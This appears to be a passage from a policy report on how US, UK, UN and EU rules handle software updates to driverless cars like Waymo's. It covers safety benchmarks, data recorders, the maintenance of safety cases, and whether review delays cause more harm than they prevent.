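Comparisons with human drivers can change even if the driverless cars do not. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at 1.13 per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022. A fleet with a constant rate of 0.5 would have gone from 56% below the human drivers' rate to 63% below it.

Data on human driving can change even when the driving itself has not. The official mileage estimates that Teoh and colleagues used changed sharply in 2024, perhaps because of an error or a new way of reporting by states.

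| 2024 | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Human crashes, compared with 2023 | 1% fewer | 4% fewer |
| Estimated human mileage, compared with 2023 | 18% lower | 29% higher |
| Human crash rate, compared with 2023 | 22% higher | 26% lower |
| Waymo's reduction, using the 2024 mileage | 83% | 31% |
| Waymo's reduction, using the 2023 mileage | 79% | 46% |

Teoh and colleagues found that this did not affect their overall conclusions. But anyone following only the San Francisco figures could have mistaken a revised estimate for a change in how Waymo's cars drive.

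The same thing happens on Waymo's hub. Between the March and June editions, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco fell from 0.70 to 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark fell faster, from 7.25 to 6.71, so Waymo's advantage shrank very slightly.

Raw incident counts are an even worse measure because they also depend on mileage and reporting rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that reported US incidents involving automated driving rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 40 million to about 120 million miles, and NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

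### When people adapt to the cars

Pedestrians, as well as drivers, may adapt once they learn that a Waymo gives way. A pedestrian who has seen many Waymos stop may be more willing to step out in front of one, which could cause more crashes as well as more hard braking.

The public crash data offer only indirect evidence of this. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. One would expect that difference, since a Waymo controls its own following distance but not that of the driver behind. If drivers behind were learning to expect cautious braking, Waymo's rear-end crashes should be falling relative to the benchmark. Up to March 2026, 73 of these crashes caused injuries, against an expected 139. Over the next three months, about 15 did, against an expected 30. The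 ratio barely changed, although 15 crashes are too few to rule out a substantial shift in either direction.

There is better evidence that Waymo has made its cars more assertive, at least in some situations. After the San Francisco power cut, it changed them to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for confirmation. The August 2025 software release made some cars more likely to drive on while a school bus was stopped, though Waymo did not intend that. Neither example shows that the fleet has become more assertive in all situations, and Waymo's hub includes no measure of how readily its cars pull out or give way.

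More assertive driving can be safer, because a car that hesitates at a green light is easier to hit from behind. But people who have grown used to a timid fleet may be surprised when it becomes more assertive. Running two releases side by side would not reveal this effect, because a cyclist can't tell which release a Waymo has and will treat them all alike.

Waymo could directly measure how other drivers adapt to its cars. Its sensors record how other people drive, so it could check whether drivers leave a smaller gap when they cut in front of a Waymo than when they cut in front of an ordinary car nearby. It could also compare how people drive on similar roads in Phoenix, where they have shared the streets with its cars for years, and in a city it has just entered.

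To separate the effects of software and traffic, engineers can run each release on logged encounters from both periods. Suppose a fleet brakes hard 400 times in the month before an update and 480 times in the month after, over the same mileage. The results might look like this:

| Hard-braking events | Encounters before the update | Encounters after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 400 | 475 |
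| New release | 405 | 480 |

Here the new release accounts for only about five of the 80 extra events. The old release would have braked almost as often in the later traffic, so withdrawing the update would do little to reduce the braking. Engineers should instead find out what changed on the streets, or whether a new map or new operating limits sent the cars down different streets.

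## British and United Nations rules for vehicles that change after approval

Waymo can compare two software versions before releasing the new one, but it doesn't have to show an American regulator the result. Britain and most countries that follow United Nations vehicle rules use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle's design before anyone can sell it. This works well for headlamps and brakes, which hardly change after the vehicle leaves the factory. A driverless car's software may change within two months of approval, so these countries also need rules on which changes require another approval.

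### The company that answers for the car in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible for how a self-driving car drives. The car needs type approval, which covers its technical safety, and authorisation, which covers its driving. To be authorised, it must pass a "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it in order to intervene. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the test depends on where and in what circumstances the car is meant to drive, so a car could pass for Milton Keynes but fail for the Highlands in winter. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), a government body, will handle both type approval and authorisation.

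Each authorised car has an Authorised Self-Driving Entity, a company that must ensure the car keeps meeting the authorisation requirements throughout its operational life. If nobody in the car is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee each journey. One company can fill both roles. If two companies split them, they will need to exchange information, because the operator would notice a sudden rise in requests for help but might not know that the other company had changed the software that week.

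The Act also gives regulators a wider choice of penalties than California has. They can issue fines, compliance notices and redress notices, and they can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation or a licence. They can use these powers after a traffic infraction, even if there was no crash. Companies can also be prosecuted if they mislead regulators about safety or ignore a statutory notice. A report like Cruise's first one, which left out the dragging, would presumably count as misleading.

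### Most of the British scheme is not yet running

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but almost all its provisions depend on secondary legislation (SHMA, *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*, 2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

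On 23 April 2026 the UK government laid regulations before Parliament for permits to run automated passenger services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. The permits are meant to support commercial pilots before the full scheme starts. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as self-driving take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. A consultation on ten draft safety principles, which officials will use to judge whether a car is safe enough, closed on 9 September 2026.

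The rules for cars already in use are at an earlier stage. The government's call for evidence on monitoring, sanctions and investigations ran from December 2025 to March 2026. An earlier call, on the safety principles, drew 80 responses, which the Department for Transport summarises in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents wanted the principles to cover software updates and "re-authorisation after major changes". Others wanted companies to report near misses, and asked the government to define the term. Several asked how a problem found on the road would lead to a change in a car's authorisation.

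These are requests from respondents, not government policy, and "major" is hard to define. The engineers who changed Waymo's prediction method in August 2025 may well have considered it a routine improvement. If the rules let a company decide whether a change is major by how much code it rewrote, they will miss many important changes.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

The Act provides for statutory inspectors who will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as Britain's investigators of air, rail and marine accidents already do. The NTSB has a similar role in the United States.

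People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who isn't trying to punish them. An inspector examining the Austin school bus case would want the remote assistant in Michigan to say frankly whether the question was confusing or a handling-time target had made them hurry. After the Cruise crash, two remote assistants who had apparently seen important parts of it never gave the company's lawyers an interview.

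However, the employer could still dismiss the assistant, and the police could still investigate. How frankly witnesses speak to the inspectors will depend on whether the employer and the police can obtain what they say. Investigations are also likely to be slow. If one takes 18 months and the company updates its software every six weeks, the cars will have had about a dozen new versions before the report appears. Inspectors should publish urgent findings early, and the regulator that can suspend the cars should have to respond to them by a fixed date.

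### The United Nations regulation is still a draft in law

In June 2026 WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States.

UN News (2026) was wrong to expect Regulation 185 to take effect about a month later. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments as a draft on 30 July, starting a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

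The global version has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of it, if any, to put into national law. In January 2026 China told the UN working party responsible for the text that Chinese national rules were based on the draft, with more detailed provisions added. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers adoption in the United States very unlikely. One obstacle is that American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas the UN text relies on an authority's judgement.

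That judgement concerns the company's safety case, which must use simulation, track tests and real driving to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The text sets general requirements, for example that the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical pass mark. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

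The company also needs a safety management system, which is its procedure for finding risks, deciding what to do about them and checking that it has done so. Auditors from inside and outside the company examine the system periodically. At Waymo, an auditor would presumably start with the Field Safety Committee and the Safety Board, and could ask for the minutes from October 2026 to see why the company kept its cars on freeways after they had started entering closed lanes again.

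Once the cars are on the road, the company must monitor them and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In October 2026 Britain complained that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent, and the European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence. They made these points in papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

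### What the car has to record

UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. The system keeps a running list of time-stamped events, such as the ADS switching on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, or the car falling back to a safer state. It also keeps a detailed record around a triggering event such as a collision, with data on the vehicle's movement and from its sensors. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the global text that requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

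In the Cruise crash, those images would have shown nearly all of the dragging, which a recorder that only just met California's rule could have missed. But they would have started just after the woman stepped into the crosswalk, whereas California requires at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. A sensible rule would combine the two and require recording to continue until the car had been stationary for a while.

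Regulators must also be able to read the data. Draft UN guidance requires companies to make it retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether stored in the car or elsewhere, and to supply the information needed to interpret it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This would have helped with Cruise, where even the engineers Cruise hired had to use the company's own software to view the data.

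The system would have been much less useful in the Austin school bus case. The Waymo hit nothing, so probably nothing triggered the system and no images were required. The published outlines of the UN requirements also don't include a record of remote assistance. In October Britain proposed agreeing on definitions for remote support, then considering rules for how an ADS should behave when expected help doesn't arrive. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had that problem during the power cut.

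### How UN and European rules treat software updates

A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates for vehicles in general. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update. Authorities audit the manufacturer's process for making these decisions.

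The regulation uses identification numbers to link a vehicle's software to its approvals. But the number has to change only if an update leads to an extension of an approval or a new one. Two cars could therefore have the same number but different software releases, if the company had judged the difference irrelevant to the approval. An investigator would also need to know which version each car was running.

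Governments are revising these rules. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) cites a 12 June notice of proposed amendments to Regulation 156, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* describes work to align the identification numbers across other regulations. For automated driving, the UN working group has put "system updates and thresholds" on a list for later work.

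In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, model development and testing, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. The same month, the European Commission proposed that findings from the road should lead explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval, and that companies should have a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The two proposals are in tension, but they could work together if companies could update freely only as long as results on the road stayed good.

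The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. They also require a safety management system and evidence that the ADS will be free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. They differ from the UN rules mainly in scope. Connected Automated Driving's *EU level* explains that the EU wrote its rules around three uses: vehicles that serve a defined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated parking. The UN rules apply whatever the vehicle is for, and the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) describes them as "use-case agnostic". The EU amended its rules in March 2026.

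### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case can go out of date even if its text stays the same. For example, evidence from simulations of an old software release may no longer apply once the cars run a new one. A maintained safety case therefore needs a measurement for each important claim and a list of the changes that would put that claim in doubt.

Take zebra crossings, where British drivers must give way to anyone already on the crossing. The company's safety case might include these claims.

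| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator on the road | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars give way to people on zebra crossings | Simulations in which the pedestrians react to the car | Failures to give way per 1,000 occupied crossings | A rate above the limit, or a change to prediction, planning or the map of crossings |
| The software predicts when a pedestrian will walk on | Recorded encounters, with separate scores for children, wheelchair users and people who pause | How often people walk on when the software expected them to wait | A worse score for any group, or a retrained model |
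| Remote assistants answer questions about crossings correctly | Tests with recorded scenes | Wrong answers in a random sample | A reworded question, a new screen or new training |

When a company reopens a claim, it should stop relying on that claim until someone has reviewed it. The cars can sometimes stay on the road. For example, a named manager might decide to keep them away from zebra crossings at school times while engineers investigate. The decision needs a deadline, or the claim could stay open for a year while the cars drive as usual.

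After a software change, engineers can check whether the new release could have altered the result behind each piece of evidence. A test of the brake discs will still hold, but engineers have to rerun any simulation that used the old prediction method. They then have to check the higher-level claims that depend on it, such as the claim that the cars are safe near schools. Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing a safety case as a diagram, makes these links easier to follow.

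Current research and standards broadly support this approach. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, calls for companies to attach safety performance indicators to their claims. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) ties the safety argument to the system's requirements throughout its life. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. This search is useful because people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed.

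Choosing good indicators is harder. The European Commission told the UN working group about a test on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash would look more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

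These scores are good for research, but not good enough for a company to treat every alarm as a breach. If a threshold flagged even 5% of ordinary trips, a fleet making half a million of them a week would have 25,000 false alarms a week. The company would do better to watch for a rise in the rate of alarms and have people examine a sample of them.

### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose it is March 2028, the British scheme is running and Regulation 185 is in force. A company with 1,000 driverless cars in Manchester changes how the cars predict what pedestrians will do. The new method is better on average. But if someone pauses halfway across a zebra crossing, perhaps to wait for a child, it sometimes predicts that they will stay there, and the car drives on in front of them. Nobody is hurt in the first few weeks.

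Under the UN rules, the company first has to decide whether the update affects the car's type approval. A cautious company would ask the approval authority, since prediction is central to how the car drives. Another might judge that the car still meets every requirement and that the safety case still holds, record that judgement, and send out the update. The authority might not see the record until the next audit.

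Britain plans to base its type approval closely on the UN rules, so it would face the same problem. The VCA would also have to consider whether the car should keep its authorisation, because failing to give way is illegal and the self-driving test requires legal driving. Secondary legislation will have to specify whether the company must tell the VCA about an update like this beforehand.

The table compares this with the same update in the United States. The British entries are based on what the government has published so far.

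| | UN rules | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the update beforehand | The approval authority, if the company decides that the approval is affected | The VCA on the same basis; rules for authorisation are still to come | Nobody outside the company |
| Is new approval needed? | Perhaps an extension | Perhaps an extension, and perhaps a new look at the authorisation | No, if the company keeps to its approved roads, hours and other conditions |
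| What the car must record if it touches nobody | Time-stamped events, but probably no images | Probably the same | Nothing under the crash recorder rules |
| Who must hear of the dangerous crossings | The authority, if they count as critical or significant | The in-use regulator, under rules still to come | Nobody, unless police issue a notice or a regulator asks |
| Who could stop the cars | The authority that granted the approval | The in-use regulator, by suspending the authorisation or licence | A state such as California; NHTSA can force a recall |

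None of these regimes guarantees that a regulator would hear about the update in time. Under the UN rules, and probably the British ones, much depends on whether the company itself thinks its change matters.

A better trigger would be a change in what the cars do. The company could run the old and new releases through 10,000 stored encounters with occupied zebra crossings. If the old release gave way in 9,998 of them and the new one in 9,975, the company would have to notify the VCA, even if the software's predictions had improved on average. Regulators would have to choose some of the encounters themselves and keep them secret, so that engineers couldn't train the software to pass the test.

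### When approval makes the cars less safe

The American approach is much faster. Waymo can fix a fault as soon as it has written and tested new software, whereas a company that needs approval must also wait for the regulator, and that delay can cause more harm than the review prevents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty update causes 10 dangerous events a week and that the company takes eight weeks to find and repair it. Without review, the fault causes 80 events. Now suppose regulators review every update and catch half of the faulty ones, but their review delays each repair by six weeks. The faulty updates they catch cause no events, while each one they miss stays in use for 14 weeks and causes 140. The average is 70 events per faulty update, which is hardly better than with no review.

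In general, if regulators catch a share *q* of faulty updates, and an ordinary repair takes *t* weeks, the review reduces harm only if the extra delay *d* satisfies

(1 − *q*)(*t* + *d*) < *t*

or, rearranged,

*d* < *qt*/(1 − *q*)

If *t* is eight weeks, the delay has to be under eight weeks when regulators catch half the faults (*q* = 0.5), and under two weeks when they catch only a fifth. This doesn't count the benefits lost by delaying ordinary improvements, some of which would also prevent crashes.

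The obvious solution is to exempt urgent repairs from advance approval. If regulators still caught half of the faulty updates but let repairs go out at once, the average would fall to 40 events, half the number without a review. Companies would be tempted to call every update urgent, so they should have to tell the regulator the same day which fault they were repairing and provide the full evidence within a few weeks. They should be free to restrict where their cars drive without approval, but not to lift those restrictions.

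The figures also show why regulators' ability to find faults matters so much. A regulator with a dozen specialists and a 2,000-page safety case might catch very little that the company's engineers missed, since they wrote the software and have all the data. Some respondents to the British call for evidence criticised the proposals for relying on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and contrasted this with how governments regulate medicines.

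International approval could ease the shortage of experts, because countries could rely on a few capable authorities instead of each assessing every car. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for authorities' competence also applied to countries that accept another's approval. Britain replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. This is practical, but a country with no specialists would find it hard to judge whether an approval was still sound after several updates, or whether conditions on its own roads were different. Companies could also choose to apply to the most lenient authority.

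The regulation itself needs some corrections. Britain found that some of its requirements had no matching method of assessment, and that some assessments had no matching requirement. In October, Japan raised the deeper problem of how to apply the rules to cars that use one AI model for the whole driving task. Regulators may be unable to see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the root cause of a crash. If they can't trace a failure to one part of the system, they will find it hard to tell which claims in the safety case an update affects.

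### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Supporters of American self-certification could reasonably argue that a company spends its time better on testing cars than on maintaining thousands of pages for auditors. A company can update the version number of a safety case without revising its content, and audits don't necessarily prevent this. For example, TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance apparently did not check how often the assistants gave the right answer.

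The American record shows that rules without a safety case still create paperwork. Waymo's first recall of 2025, for example, covered software that its whole fleet had stopped using months earlier. Recall law also barely covers what evidence a company should have before it releases software. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and monitoring after deployment. The agency plans to take comments until 31 July 2027, and companies could ignore the updated guidance.

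An auditor can look for signs that a safety case is only paperwork. If the software has changed 15 times in two years and no claim has been reopened, probably nobody is checking the claims. Another bad sign is a company raising an indicator's limit just after the cars exceed it. The best test is probably for the auditor to choose a claim at random, without warning, and ask for the video behind its indicator. For the zebra crossings, the auditor could watch 200 encounters that the company had counted as safe. If the car failed to give way in three of them, the company would have to reopen the claim and explain why its monitoring had missed the failures.
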